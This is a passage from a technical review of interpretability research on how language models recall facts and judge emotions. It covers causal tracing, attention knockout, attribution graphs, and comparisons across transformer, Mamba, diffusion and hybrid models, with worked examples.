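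Subject heads would help explain why an edit's effects spread to other questions. If an edit makes the state at "Reus" suggest Britain, a head that reads nationality from the subject will promote British answers to many questions. But Hase and colleagues showed that successful edits are poor evidence of where a fact is stored, so the comparison supports Liu and colleagues' claim about the side effects of editing at the subject more than their claim about where the model gets the answer.

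### Tracing backwards from the prediction

Direct attribution stops at the outputs that enter the final sum. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, continue the decomposition down through the network:

1. Start with the last position's hidden state after the final layer.
2. Split this state into the vectors that were added to form it. These are the previous hidden state, the MLP output and what each head read from each position.
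3. Keep the vectors whose importance exceeds a threshold, for example 0.03.
4. Repeat the procedure for the states these vectors came from, until only token embeddings remain.

The importance of a vector depends on how close it is to the sum. For $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$,

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\right)$$

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

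where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the vectors (4, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to (3, 1). Their proximities are 2, 1 and 0, so their importances are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The third vector changed the result, but it gets no credit because it points away from the sum.

Ferrando and Voita's method processed a batch of 50 John and Mary sentences in 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated method based on patching. The routes it found in GPT-2 small included most of the heads identified in earlier patching experiments, along with others that were active for nearly any sentence. Ferrando and Voita removed these general-purpose heads by subtracting the results for contrasting sentences with three different names.

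Unlike patching, the method doesn't need a contrasting prompt. Ferrando and Voita argue that the choice of contrast can distort results. In one of their examples, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. An earlier study used prompts with the starting year "01" as the contrast. But "01" still requires the model to choose a larger number, and the attention heads that make this comparison remained active in Ferrando and Voita's routes. These heads became less important with "00" as the contrast.

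*The Same But Different* (2024), which used both approaches to study multilingual models, notes the corresponding disadvantage that information flow routes tend to yield larger circuits with more generic components.

An edge's importance in these routes measures how much of a hidden state a vector makes up, whereas a knockout experiment measures how the answer changes when the edge is removed. A vector can make up most of a hidden state and still have no effect on whether the model answers "Apple" or "Google". The method also treats attention weights as constants, so it traces what a head moved but not why the head attended to that position.

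Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, add that the importances have no sign, so components that promote an answer can look like those that suppress it. Their method, UNPACK, assigns positive and negative credit and can trace it through queries and keys as well as values. It ranked the correct name highest on 97 of 100 John and Mary prompts in GPT-2 small. But it needs rules for dividing credit when several inputs together determine an attention weight. One version gives a third each to the query, key and value. Such a rule is a convention, and researchers still need to intervene on the model to check whether the resulting route affects the answer.

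### From Dallas to Austin

Token positions and attention heads are coarse units for studying recall that may take two steps. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could infer Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Blocking attention to "Dallas" would damage the answer in both cases, so it wouldn't show which route the model used.

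*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to examine how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku processes this prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few texts and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

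The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its input. Additional error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The researchers then discard weak edges and group similar features by hand.

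In the graph for Dallas, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model produce words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

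The swap is strong evidence that a representation of the state can determine the answer. It doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on the Texas representation rather than on the shortcut, partly because the researchers chose how strongly to suppress and activate features. They had to use larger values for some swaps with places that weren't US states. *ADAG* (2026) reports that another group found very similar circuitry for these questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the two-step route doesn't seem specific to Claude.

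Attribution graphs also independently support additive recall. Ameisen and colleagues traced "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in an 18-layer model and found two paths. One led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other led from Michael Jordan to basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had less effect on the other path. The path from Jordan also lowered the logit of "football", so the contributions include suppressing competing answers as well as promoting the correct one.

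These examples are favourable cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output without computing it the way the MLP does.

### What attribution graphs leave out about attention

Ameisen and colleagues hold all attention weights at their values from the normal run to keep the graph's edges linear, and they do the same in their interventions. A graph can therefore show that information moved from "Dallas" to a later position, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". In the three-step account, the relation influences what the last position reads from the subject, and these graphs can't test that.

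For some prompts, this leaves out nearly everything of interest. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model copied that word rather than another.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so they write it as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

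$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_{QK} f_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of features at the reading position and the position it reads from, $f_i$ and $f_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads seem to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the key computation of selected heads, without changing what those heads would copy. The model then predicted generic names for aunts.

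This explains individual scores better than it explains attention weights. The softmax computes each weight from the scores at all positions, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of other words. Researchers can inspect those scores too, but Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find the ones that matter.

### Heads and MLPs can both select an attribute

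Most of the evidence from GPT-2 suggests that attention makes the final selection, but MLPs at the last position sometimes seem to do it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that either component can do this. They consider $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, such as birthplace and occupation, with one attribute for each combination. They store the facts in each subject's embedding rather than in an MLP, with a separate block of numbers for each relation.

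The model then only has to select the right block, which an MLP can do with a simple gate. Suppose the block for birthplace is (1, 0, 1) and the block for occupation is (0, 1, 1). If the prompt is about the birthplace, the MLP subtracts 1 from every number in the occupation block and sets negative results to zero. This leaves (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which contains only the birthplace.

Their theorem gives two constructions with a single layer:

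| Component that selects | Size of that component | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | Three layers, width proportional to $R \log N$ | $6R\log N + 1$ |
| Attention | $R$ heads of dimension $6\log N$, no MLP | $6R\log N + 6\log R + 1$ |

In the attention version, each head is just large enough to carry one block. The embedding needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of subjects because it stores a short code for each attribute. The facts still take up space, but in the embedding table, which has one row per subject, rather than in the weights that process them.

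To test whether training produces such a network, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. They fixed attention to be uniform, so the MLP had to select the attribute. After training, they froze the MLP, invented new facts and wrote these into the subject embeddings in the format the model had learned. The frozen MLP retrieved many of the new facts, so it had learned a general procedure for selecting attributes rather than a list of facts.

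When the embeddings were too small to hold everything, 78% to 84% of the models' errors gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. Models with fixed random embeddings made this kind of error much less often at similar accuracy. A selector that fails to suppress the other blocks would produce this pattern.

Real models have many layers and often need several tokens for a name, so their equivalent of these embeddings would be the enriched state at the subject's last token. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether linear probes could predict the answer's output vector from that state, using facts known to two Llama models and Qwen3 14B. Probes at the best layer, about three quarters of the way through each network, gave the correct first token for 53% to 55% of facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer.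 This shows that the subject's state contains attributes in an easily readable form, but the researchers acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. The evidence doesn't establish whether heads, MLPs or both select the attribute in those models.

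## Do other models recall facts in the same way?

The three-step account of enrichment, relation transfer and extraction comes from experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models with similar designs. Researchers have since run the same kinds of intervention on newer transformers and on models that move information between positions in other ways.

### Early attention in Qwen

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Five belong to the GPT family, three to Llama and five to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and four come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each model, Choe and colleagues took 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly and ran three tests at the subject's last token:

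1. **Restoration.** Run ordinary causal tracing, restoring one clean activation at a time.
2. **Severing.** Restore a clean hidden state but hold an attention or MLP output at its corrupted value, as Meng and colleagues did to test the role of the MLPs.
3. **Sublayer knockout.** On the intact prompt, set the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers and measure a version of the attributes rate.

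In this version, a token also counts if a separate model scores it as similar enough in meaning to a word on the list. The cut-off is rough, since "art" and "painting" pass with a similarity of 0.72 but "movie" and "cinema" fail with 0.68.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoration pointed to early MLPs, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, early attention outputs stood out instead. To find out whether a few layers account for most of the effect, Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a measure better known from income inequality. For $L$ layers with effects $e_1, \dots, e_L$,

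$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2L \sum_i e_i}$$

Four layers with equal effects give a coefficient of 0. If one of the four has the entire effect, the coefficient is 0.75, the maximum for four layers. In both Qwen-based models, the attention effect was highly concentrated and peaked in layer 4. The coefficient doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it can help identify which layer to sever, but not whether attention contributes more than the MLPs.

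Choe and colleagues then severed the layers with the most concentrated effects. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Severing attention did less damage in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, although the restoration results had suggested the opposite. The knockout test again suggested that attention was important in the two Qwen-based models, where setting early attention outputs to zero sharply reduced the number of related words. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing early MLP outputs had this effect.

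Choe and colleagues trust the knockout more. They argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer, while nothing replaces a severed MLP. The design of the severing test may be another reason. The test restores a clean state only at the subject's last token and leaves the subject's other tokens noisy. Attention at the last token therefore takes in noise from them whether or not it is severed. An MLP reads only the clean state, so severing it makes a much bigger difference.

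The knockout has a different weakness. If it stops the model from combining "Beats" and "Music", the model will produce fewer words about the company, even if early attention only assembles the name and stores nothing. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, which need no assembly, and Qwen's attention effect remained, so assembly can't fully explain it. A head can also transform what it reads from its own position, so Qwen's early heads may themselves add something about the subject.

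Even so, early attention seems to work alongside Qwen's MLPs, since severing the MLPs removed most of the effect there too. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also traced Qwen2.5 7B and found that early MLPs have the main effect and early attention has a secondary one. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found both attention and MLP sublayers active at the subject's tokens in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but they used gradient estimates, which can be very inaccurate for factual recall.

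### Architecture or training?

The DeepSeek model that relies on early attention is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its much larger model, R1. Its architecture and most of its training are Qwen's, so it is not a second, independent case of early attention. The DeepSeek model built from Llama 3.1 8B relies on early MLPs, as Llama does. The comparison did not include R1 itself.

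A model's family doesn't predict every result either. In the knockout test, early attention mattered most in Llama 3.2 3B. It also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were inconsistent.

Choe and colleagues checked whether MLP width, the number of attention heads, the type of attention or vocabulary size could explain the pattern, and none did. For example, the Llama and Qwen models all use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, but their traces differ. The families also differ in training data and procedure, so the comparison can't show that architecture is responsible. Training two architectures on the same text would be a cleaner test.

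### When the subject is in a picture

Venhoff and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images, such as which country a pictured glacier is in. They counted only questions for which the model had identified the subject correctly. Even then, 11 of 14 models recalled fewer facts when shown a picture of the subject than when given its name in text. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for the language model it was built from.

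Three LLaVA-style models lacked the early site at the subject. Probes could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle layers on, after the hidden states had passed the early MLPs. Venhoff and colleagues recovered 35% of the lost accuracy by inserting early MLP outputs from the original language model, compared with 16% when they inserted them at random positions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lost little or no accuracy, identified objects early and had both sites. This is good evidence that later layers can't fully replace the early MLPs.

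### Attention knockout without attention

Mamba is a language model that has no attention sublayers. Each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it one token at a time. For one channel of a layer,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the input at position $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ what enters it and $C_t$ what the position reads from it. Writing out the recurrence shows how much position $r$ receives from an earlier position $c$:

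$$y_r = \sum_{c \leq r} M_{rc}\,u_c, \qquad M_{rc} = C_r A_r A_{r-1} \cdots A_{c+1} B_c$$

The number $M_{rc}$ acts like an attention weight. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set it to zero for chosen pairs of positions, usually in nine consecutive layers. For example, if every $A$ is 0.5, every $B$ and $C$ is 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1, then each input contributes 1 to the third output, which is 3. Blocking the first position lowers that output to 2 and leaves the other two contributions unchanged, because there is no softmax to rescale them. The method doesn't block the short convolution in Mamba layers, which also mixes neighbouring positions.

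Endy and colleagues compared GPT-2 with two generations of Mamba and with Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 672 CounterFact prompts that all these models completed correctly, so differences between the models can't come from differences in the facts. Blocking the subject clearly lowered the answer's probability in every model, always in layers somewhat past the middle. They found the same dependence in Llama 3 and Mistral.

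In the Mamba models, information about the subject travels through channels whose state decays slowly. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the channels had almost the same effect as blocking them all, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had little or none. This makes sense because the information has to last from the subject to the end of the prompt.

GPT-2 depended on the relation's tokens in very early layers, but the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. Information about the relation therefore doesn't have to reach the last position before information about the subject. Blocking the first token hurt GPT-2 and nearly all the Llama and Mistral models, but not Mamba. This fits the idea that the first token is an attention sink, because blocking a sink makes softmax shift its share of attention to other positions, and Mamba has no softmax.

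In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose when Endy and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the last position to itself in the final layers. In Mamba-1 it rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before, and blocking the last layer alone was enough. Endy and colleagues call this surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

The rise could occur without any improvement in the model's recall of these facts. The correct answer already ranked first on every prompt, so anything that shifts probability towards the top-ranked token will favour it. In the earlier example with logits of 3, 1 and 0, tripling all three raises the top token's probability from 0.84 to 0.997 without changing the order. Perhaps the last layer normally spreads probability over several plausible continuations, and the knockout prevents this. Running the same knockout on prompts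 that the model gets wrong would test the idea. If the probability of the wrong answers also rose to nearly 1, the effect would have little to do with recalling facts.

### Models that read in both directions

GPT, Llama and Mamba all process text from left to right. Masked diffusion language models instead learn to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. They generate an answer by starting from masks and replacing them over several steps.

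Park and Jo traced two diffusion language models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, and compared each with a similar left-to-right model. They paired LLaDA with Llama 3 8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5 7B, whose weights Dream's training started from. All four models had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention.

Restoring the early site had less effect in the diffusion models. For facts that the models gave a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, it recovered up to 78% of the lost probability in Llama but only 14% in LLaDA. The corresponding figures were 77% for Qwen and 35% for Dream. The difference persisted at every level of confidence. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

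As a check, they set ten consecutive MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero and measured how much the answer's log-probability fell. The layers that mattered most were nearly the same as those found by restoration in causal tracing, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. In Qwen, by contrast, the results of restoration and severing did not agree.

LLaDA differs in what its early MLPs take as input. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, masked the subject instead of adding noise, then restored clean outputs at the subject's positions. The first layer's attention was the only single sublayer with a large effect, and restoring it recovered about 24% of the lost probability. Restoring the MLPs in the next eight layers together recovered 78%, and adding the first layer's attention raised this to 94%.

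They then restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in that first layer. Letting these tokens attend only to the relation's words preserved 84% of the attention effect, while letting them attend only to the subject's own tokens preserved 21%. So in LLaDA, information from the relation's words reaches the subject's tokens before the MLPs look up the fact. This can't happen in a left-to-right model when the relation comes after the subject.

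Guo, Mao and Guo also found a second peak at the subject, in layers 18 to 25, when they restored ten layers at a time. It vanished when they restored one layer at a time, so it was a sum of many small effects. When they held these later layers at their corrupted values, restoring the early layers recovered only 2% of the lost probability. The later layers seem to pass on a result that the early layers have already produced.

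### Editing diffusion models

The shared early site suggests that editing methods should transfer, and they do for short answers. Park and Jo adapted MEMIT, which changes several MLP layers, and successfully inserted new one-token answers in 92% of cases in LLaDA and 97% in Dream. With four-token answers, the success rate fell to 27% in LLaDA and 34% in Dream, compared with 89% in Llama and 95% in Qwen.

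The problem was how Park and Jo had optimised the edit, rather than its location. They had used only fully masked answers, but the model also has to continue from partly completed ones. For instance, after an edit that should have produced "trance", LLaDA wrote "dance", which shares only its second token. When they included partly revealed answers in the optimisation, success with four tokens rose to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream.

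Because the subject and relation are mixed, an edit fitted to one wording may also fail on another. When Guo, Mao and Guo fitted edits to versions of the statement with parts of the relation masked, success on reworded prompts rose from 54% to 68% in LLaDA and from 72% to 99% in Dream. Reversed questions, which give the new answer and ask for the subject, needed a separate edit. With only a forward edit, LLaDA answered about 22% of them correctly, even though it can read in both directions. Adding reverse edits, also fitted to several masked versions, raised this to 63%.

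### Attention and recurrence in hybrid models

Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent layers like Mamba's. Two studies from 2026 examine what each kind of layer does, but they test facts supplied in the prompt, not facts stored in the weights. Their results help explain how information reaches the answer, but not enrichment.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, let a model read a context, then kept only its attention memory or only its recurrent state before asking a question. Qwen3.5 4B looked up a dictionary entry with 89% accuracy using attention alone and 0% using recurrence alone. It followed an instruction to answer in a particular language 1% of the time with attention alone and 70% with recurrence alone. With only its attention memory of "Answer only in French", a model could name French as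 the required language but still answered in English.

Deleting one memory leaves the model in a state it would not normally reach. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention memory of one context with the recurrent state of another. In every case, Qwen3.5 4B then gave the dictionary value from the first context in the language requested by the second. Falcon-H1 34B did this in about 72% of cases, so the division between its two memories was less clean.

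Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, show that recurrent layers can also take part in retrieval. They tell the model, for example, that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then ask where the ball is. The model has to identify "Alice" before it can find "garden". To test whether the last position's hidden state holds the name or already holds the place, they copy it into a different story.

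In hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried the name forward and the attention layers were mostly responsible for turning it into a place. But in some models, writing a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of that fact's answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Three of the seven hybrids tested showed no such effect. So although recurrence alone failed completely in the dictionary test, that doesn't mean recurrent memory is useless for retrieval in an intact model.

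### Which findings recur, and in models of what size?

GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Mamba all depend on the subject in layers past the middle. Any model has to use the subject to answer correctly, for example to name the owner of a particular company, so the similar depth is more informative than the dependence itself. Early MLPs at the subject tokens are important in all the text-only transformer families tested and in the diffusion models, while the contribution of early attention varies. Mamba has no separate MLP sublayers, so it has no direct counterpart to the early MLP contribution. It also doesn't show the early arrival of relation information or the strong effect of the first token, and LLaDA's subject state isn't independent of the relation.

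All of these models are small by current standards. The largest model these studies traced for facts stored in the weights has 14 billion parameters. Venhoff and colleagues benchmarked a model with 124 billion parameters but traced only models with 7 to 13 billion. The hybrid studies used models with up to 48 billion, but only for facts in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and sends each token through only a few of the many small MLPs in a layer. Tracing such a model would require finding which of these MLPs enrich a given subject. None of the models traced here for stored facts has that design.

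## Where does a model gather information about an emotion?

To label "A housemate came at me with a knife" as fear, a model has to judge the situation from words spread across the description. The description contains no name whose last token would be an obvious place to collect this information. Tak and colleagues looked for the layers in which the judgement reaches the last position. They studied ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families, and ran their most detailed tests on the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B.

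They deleted or swapped whole sublayer outputs and hidden states rather than blocking attention edges, so their experiments can show in which layers the last position takes in information about the emotion, but not which words that information comes from.

### What the filter does to the results

Troiano and colleagues, who built the crowd-enVENT dataset in 2023, also had the writers rate each event on scales such as how pleasant it was and how responsible someone else was for it. Tak and colleagues report a total of 6,800 descriptions, but the counts they list (250 each for guilt and shame, 500 for each of the other 11 labels) add up to 6,000.

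The analysis includes only the descriptions for which a model chose the writer's label, about 40% or somewhat more. Tracing correct answers makes sense, but this filter affects the conclusions in several ways.

Every model starts from 100% accuracy, so a knockout can only lower it. On the full dataset, a knockout would also correct some wrong labels, so the net loss would be smaller. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses. If a model knew the answer for 35% of texts and guessed evenly among the 13 labels for the rest, it would be right 40% of the time, and one in eight of its correct answers would be a guess.

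The filter also removes reasonable answers, such as "joy" for the strawberry cobbler, which is labelled "pride". The remaining descriptions probably favour events with a conventional emotional meaning. They also differ from model to model, and some emotions have few examples left.

### When the emotion reaches the last position

Probes with a hidden layer performed best at about the same depth as linear ones, around layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. Swapping hidden states between descriptions had no effect in the early layers, but from around layer 10 it usually made the model give the source text's emotion.

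An early swap fails because later attention sublayers can still read the destination text and supply its emotion. By the time of a late swap, what the remaining sublayers read no longer changes the answer, so the swap succeeds. The last position gets information about the description only through attention, so the decisive information must arrive between the early and late layers. This argument doesn't depend on attention weights or on how the model encodes emotions.

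The exact layer is less certain because Tak and colleagues swapped five consecutive layers at a time. When hidden states are swapped, each swap overwrites the previous one, and no other position attends to the last position. Swapping the states of layers 8 to 12 therefore has the same effect as swapping only the state after layer 12. The plots label each window by its middle layer, so a jump at layer 10 would reflect the state after layer 12.

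Sublayer outputs don't have this problem, because each is a separate term of the running sum. Swapping attention outputs worked in layers 9 to 11, and swapping MLP outputs worked in slightly later layers. Neither worked well in the final layers. In the closer test with 200 pairs and three-layer windows, layer 10 had the most successful transfers and the fewest unchanged labels. Some labels changed to an emotion similar to the source's. Tak and colleagues counted these as failures, so the success rate understates how much the swap influenced the answer.

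The instruction and the two solved examples are the same in both prompts, so the transferred emotion must come from the description. This makes the swaps more informative than the knockouts, which also delete any information the last position has received from the rest of the prompt.

### Deleting one layer or several

The knockouts point to the same layers. When Tak and colleagues zeroed outputs one layer at a time in Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy dropped clearly for the attention output of layer 10. Replacing the output with random noise had the same effect, so the drop is unlikely to be an artifact of zeroing. When they knocked out three layers at a time, accuracy fell most for layers 9 to 11, whether they removed attention or MLP outputs. At layer 10, removing the attention output reduced accuracy considerably more than removing the MLP output.

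After layer 10, attention outputs hardly mattered, even when the researchers deleted a layer's attention output at every position in the prompt. The model therefore seems to have finished moving the information it needs by then. MLP outputs also became less important, but not as much.

Transfer became more successful as the window grew from one layer to three and then five, but it still peaked at layer 10. Larger models needed the wider windows. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar difference between small and larger models for single-layer knockouts on texts that contain emotion words. Deleting the attention output of layer 9 lowered the small Llama's accuracy by 52.5%. (Layers 9 and 10 may be the same layer, numbered from zero in one case and from one in the other.) In Llama 8B and Gemma 9B, deleting the attention output of any single layer lowered accuracy by at most 20%.

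In the larger models, then, emotions can be transferred in the middle layers, but the answer does not have to pass through any single one of them. These models may spread the transfer over several layers, or later layers may make up for a missing one.

One finding seems to contradict the emphasis on middle layers. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared messages about being accepted into a PhD programme, being rejected from one, and receiving an email about one. Copying hidden states from the good news into the neutral message had the largest effect at 53% to 66% of the model's depth, in line with the results above. For the bad news, the effect was largest at 14% to 27%.

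The definition of the peak may explain this difference. Venkatesh measures the change in a score that rises with words such as "congratulations", and defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change. Bad news should lower this score. Unless the analysis reverses the sign for bad news, the peak is the layer where the swap lowers the score least. That would tend to be an early layer, where a swap at the last position does almost nothing, so the result is weak evidence that models process negative emotions early.

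### Naming the first word

The middle layers might matter for any task with this prompt format. To check, Tak and colleagues kept the format but asked for the first word of each description, so the correct answer for "My dog died last week" was "My". In this task, attention outputs in the final layers had the largest effect, and the effect was less clearly confined to a few layers. The emotion results also held when they reworded the prompt or changed the number of solved examples.

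The format alone therefore can't explain the peak around layer 10. But the control only requires the model to copy the first word from the prompt, while an emotion label requires a judgement about the whole event. A closer control would require another judgement about the same descriptions, such as whether the event took place at home, at work or at school. If layers 9 to 11 mattered there too, the model would be using them to transfer judgements about a text in general, not only those about emotion. This is plausible, since information about the subject of a fact also reaches the last position somewhat past the middle of the network.

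### Which words does the last position read?

Tak and colleagues propose that the middle attention sublayers gather emotional information from the other tokens, and that the MLPs then process it. The swaps and knockouts support this timing. The evidence about where the information comes from is a record of the three tokens that the last position attended to most in each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Early layers mostly attended to tokens that mark the structure of the prompt. Layer 9 was the first to attend to emotionally important words in the description, and the last few layers mostly attended to the last position itself.

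A high attention weight shows where a head reads, but not how much the answer depends on what it reads there. In the earlier worked example, the first token received half of a head's attention and contributed nothing.

Other measurements of attention also gave different results. *Whether, Not Which* found that the most attended tokens were the marker at the start of the text, punctuation, the labels "joy" and "sadness" from the solved examples, and the word "emotions" in the instruction, whether or not the description contained emotion words. The paper does report some sensitivity to emotion words in layers 6 to 12 of the small Llama.

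The findings may differ because the studies compare different things. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) measured attention while a model wrote an empathetic reply. Averaged over layers and heads, the start marker received 34.8% of the attention and the user's message only 5.8%. But within that message, emotion-related tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the others. Emotional words can therefore receive more attention than the rest of the message and still rank far below the start marker when all tokens are compared.

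Attention to "joy" and "sadness" could also matter for the answer. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J classify text using solved examples in the prompt, with emotion as one of four tasks. They prevented the label words in the examples from attending to the text before them. Predictions changed most when they blocked this attention in the first five layers, and hardly at all when they blocked it in the last five. Label words therefore seem to collect information about their examples in early layers, and the last position can read that information in later layers.

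In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the solved examples in two models that accept sound as well as text. Blocking attention to the example labels in every layer reduced the models' accuracy at recognising emotions in speech to nearly zero. Guessing among the four categories would give 25%, so the models had probably stopped producing valid labels, rather than misjudging the emotion. Tak and colleagues compare only the logits of the 13 labels, which hides this kind of failure. But deleting an attention output could still have removed information from the example labels that affected how the 13 ranked.

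### An experiment with blocked edges

Attention knockout could show which words the emotion comes from:

1. Take descriptions that the model labels correctly. Record the logit of the correct emotion minus that of its closest rival.
2. Stop the last position from attending to the description, in a window of about three layers. Leave the start marker readable, since blocking it could disrupt the model for other reasons. Move the window through the network.
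3. Instead, stop the tokens between the description and the last position, such as "Answer", from attending to the description. This cuts off a relay through them.
4. Block both routes at once.
5. Repeat step 2 with single words, such as "knife", and with other words that receive as much attention.

If the last position reads the description directly, step 2 should do most of its damage around layers 9 to 11. If the information passes through "Answer", step 2 should have little effect and step 3 should do its damage in earlier layers. If either route is enough on its own, only step 4 will do serious damage. The comparison in step 5 shows whether emotional words matter more than their attention weights suggest. A small effect for "knife" wouldn't mean the word is unimportant, because later words in the description may already contain information from it.

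Tak and colleagues deleted sublayer outputs at each of the last five positions and found a critical layer only at the last one. A relay that depends on a single layer at "Answer" is therefore unlikely, but a relay could still build up there over several layers.

### What the audio studies blocked

No one seems to have published this experiment with written descriptions of events. The closest tests use audio language models, which turn a recording into a sequence of vectors that the language model processes like tokens.

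In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) gave three such models recordings followed by prompts like "The speaker's emotion is". The models had to choose between five emotions or, in other tests, identify the speaker's gender, the language or an animal. The researchers then blocked the last position from attending to the recording, while the other positions could still attend to it. Accuracy dropped notably in most cases, so the information about the recording available through the text tokens wasn't enough.

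This kind of intervention suits an emotion task, but Yang and colleagues describe the result for all four attributes together and give no separate figure for emotion. Two of the models were poor at recognising emotions, with average accuracies of 33.5% and 43.2%, compared with 20% for guessing. The third reached 64.4%. Yang and colleagues did not vary which layers they blocked, so the experiment doesn't show at which layers the information moves.

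Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, a study from August 2026, compared a direct route with a relay in four newer audio models. They blocked one of three connections at a time, in windows of five layers:

- from the recording to the answer
- from the recording to the text prompt
- from the text prompt to the answer

The direct connection from the audio to the answer generally mattered most for transcribing speech, while the two connections through the prompt generally mattered more for multiple-choice questions about recordings. Information tended to pass from the audio to the prompt in earlier layers, and often from the prompt to the answer in later ones.

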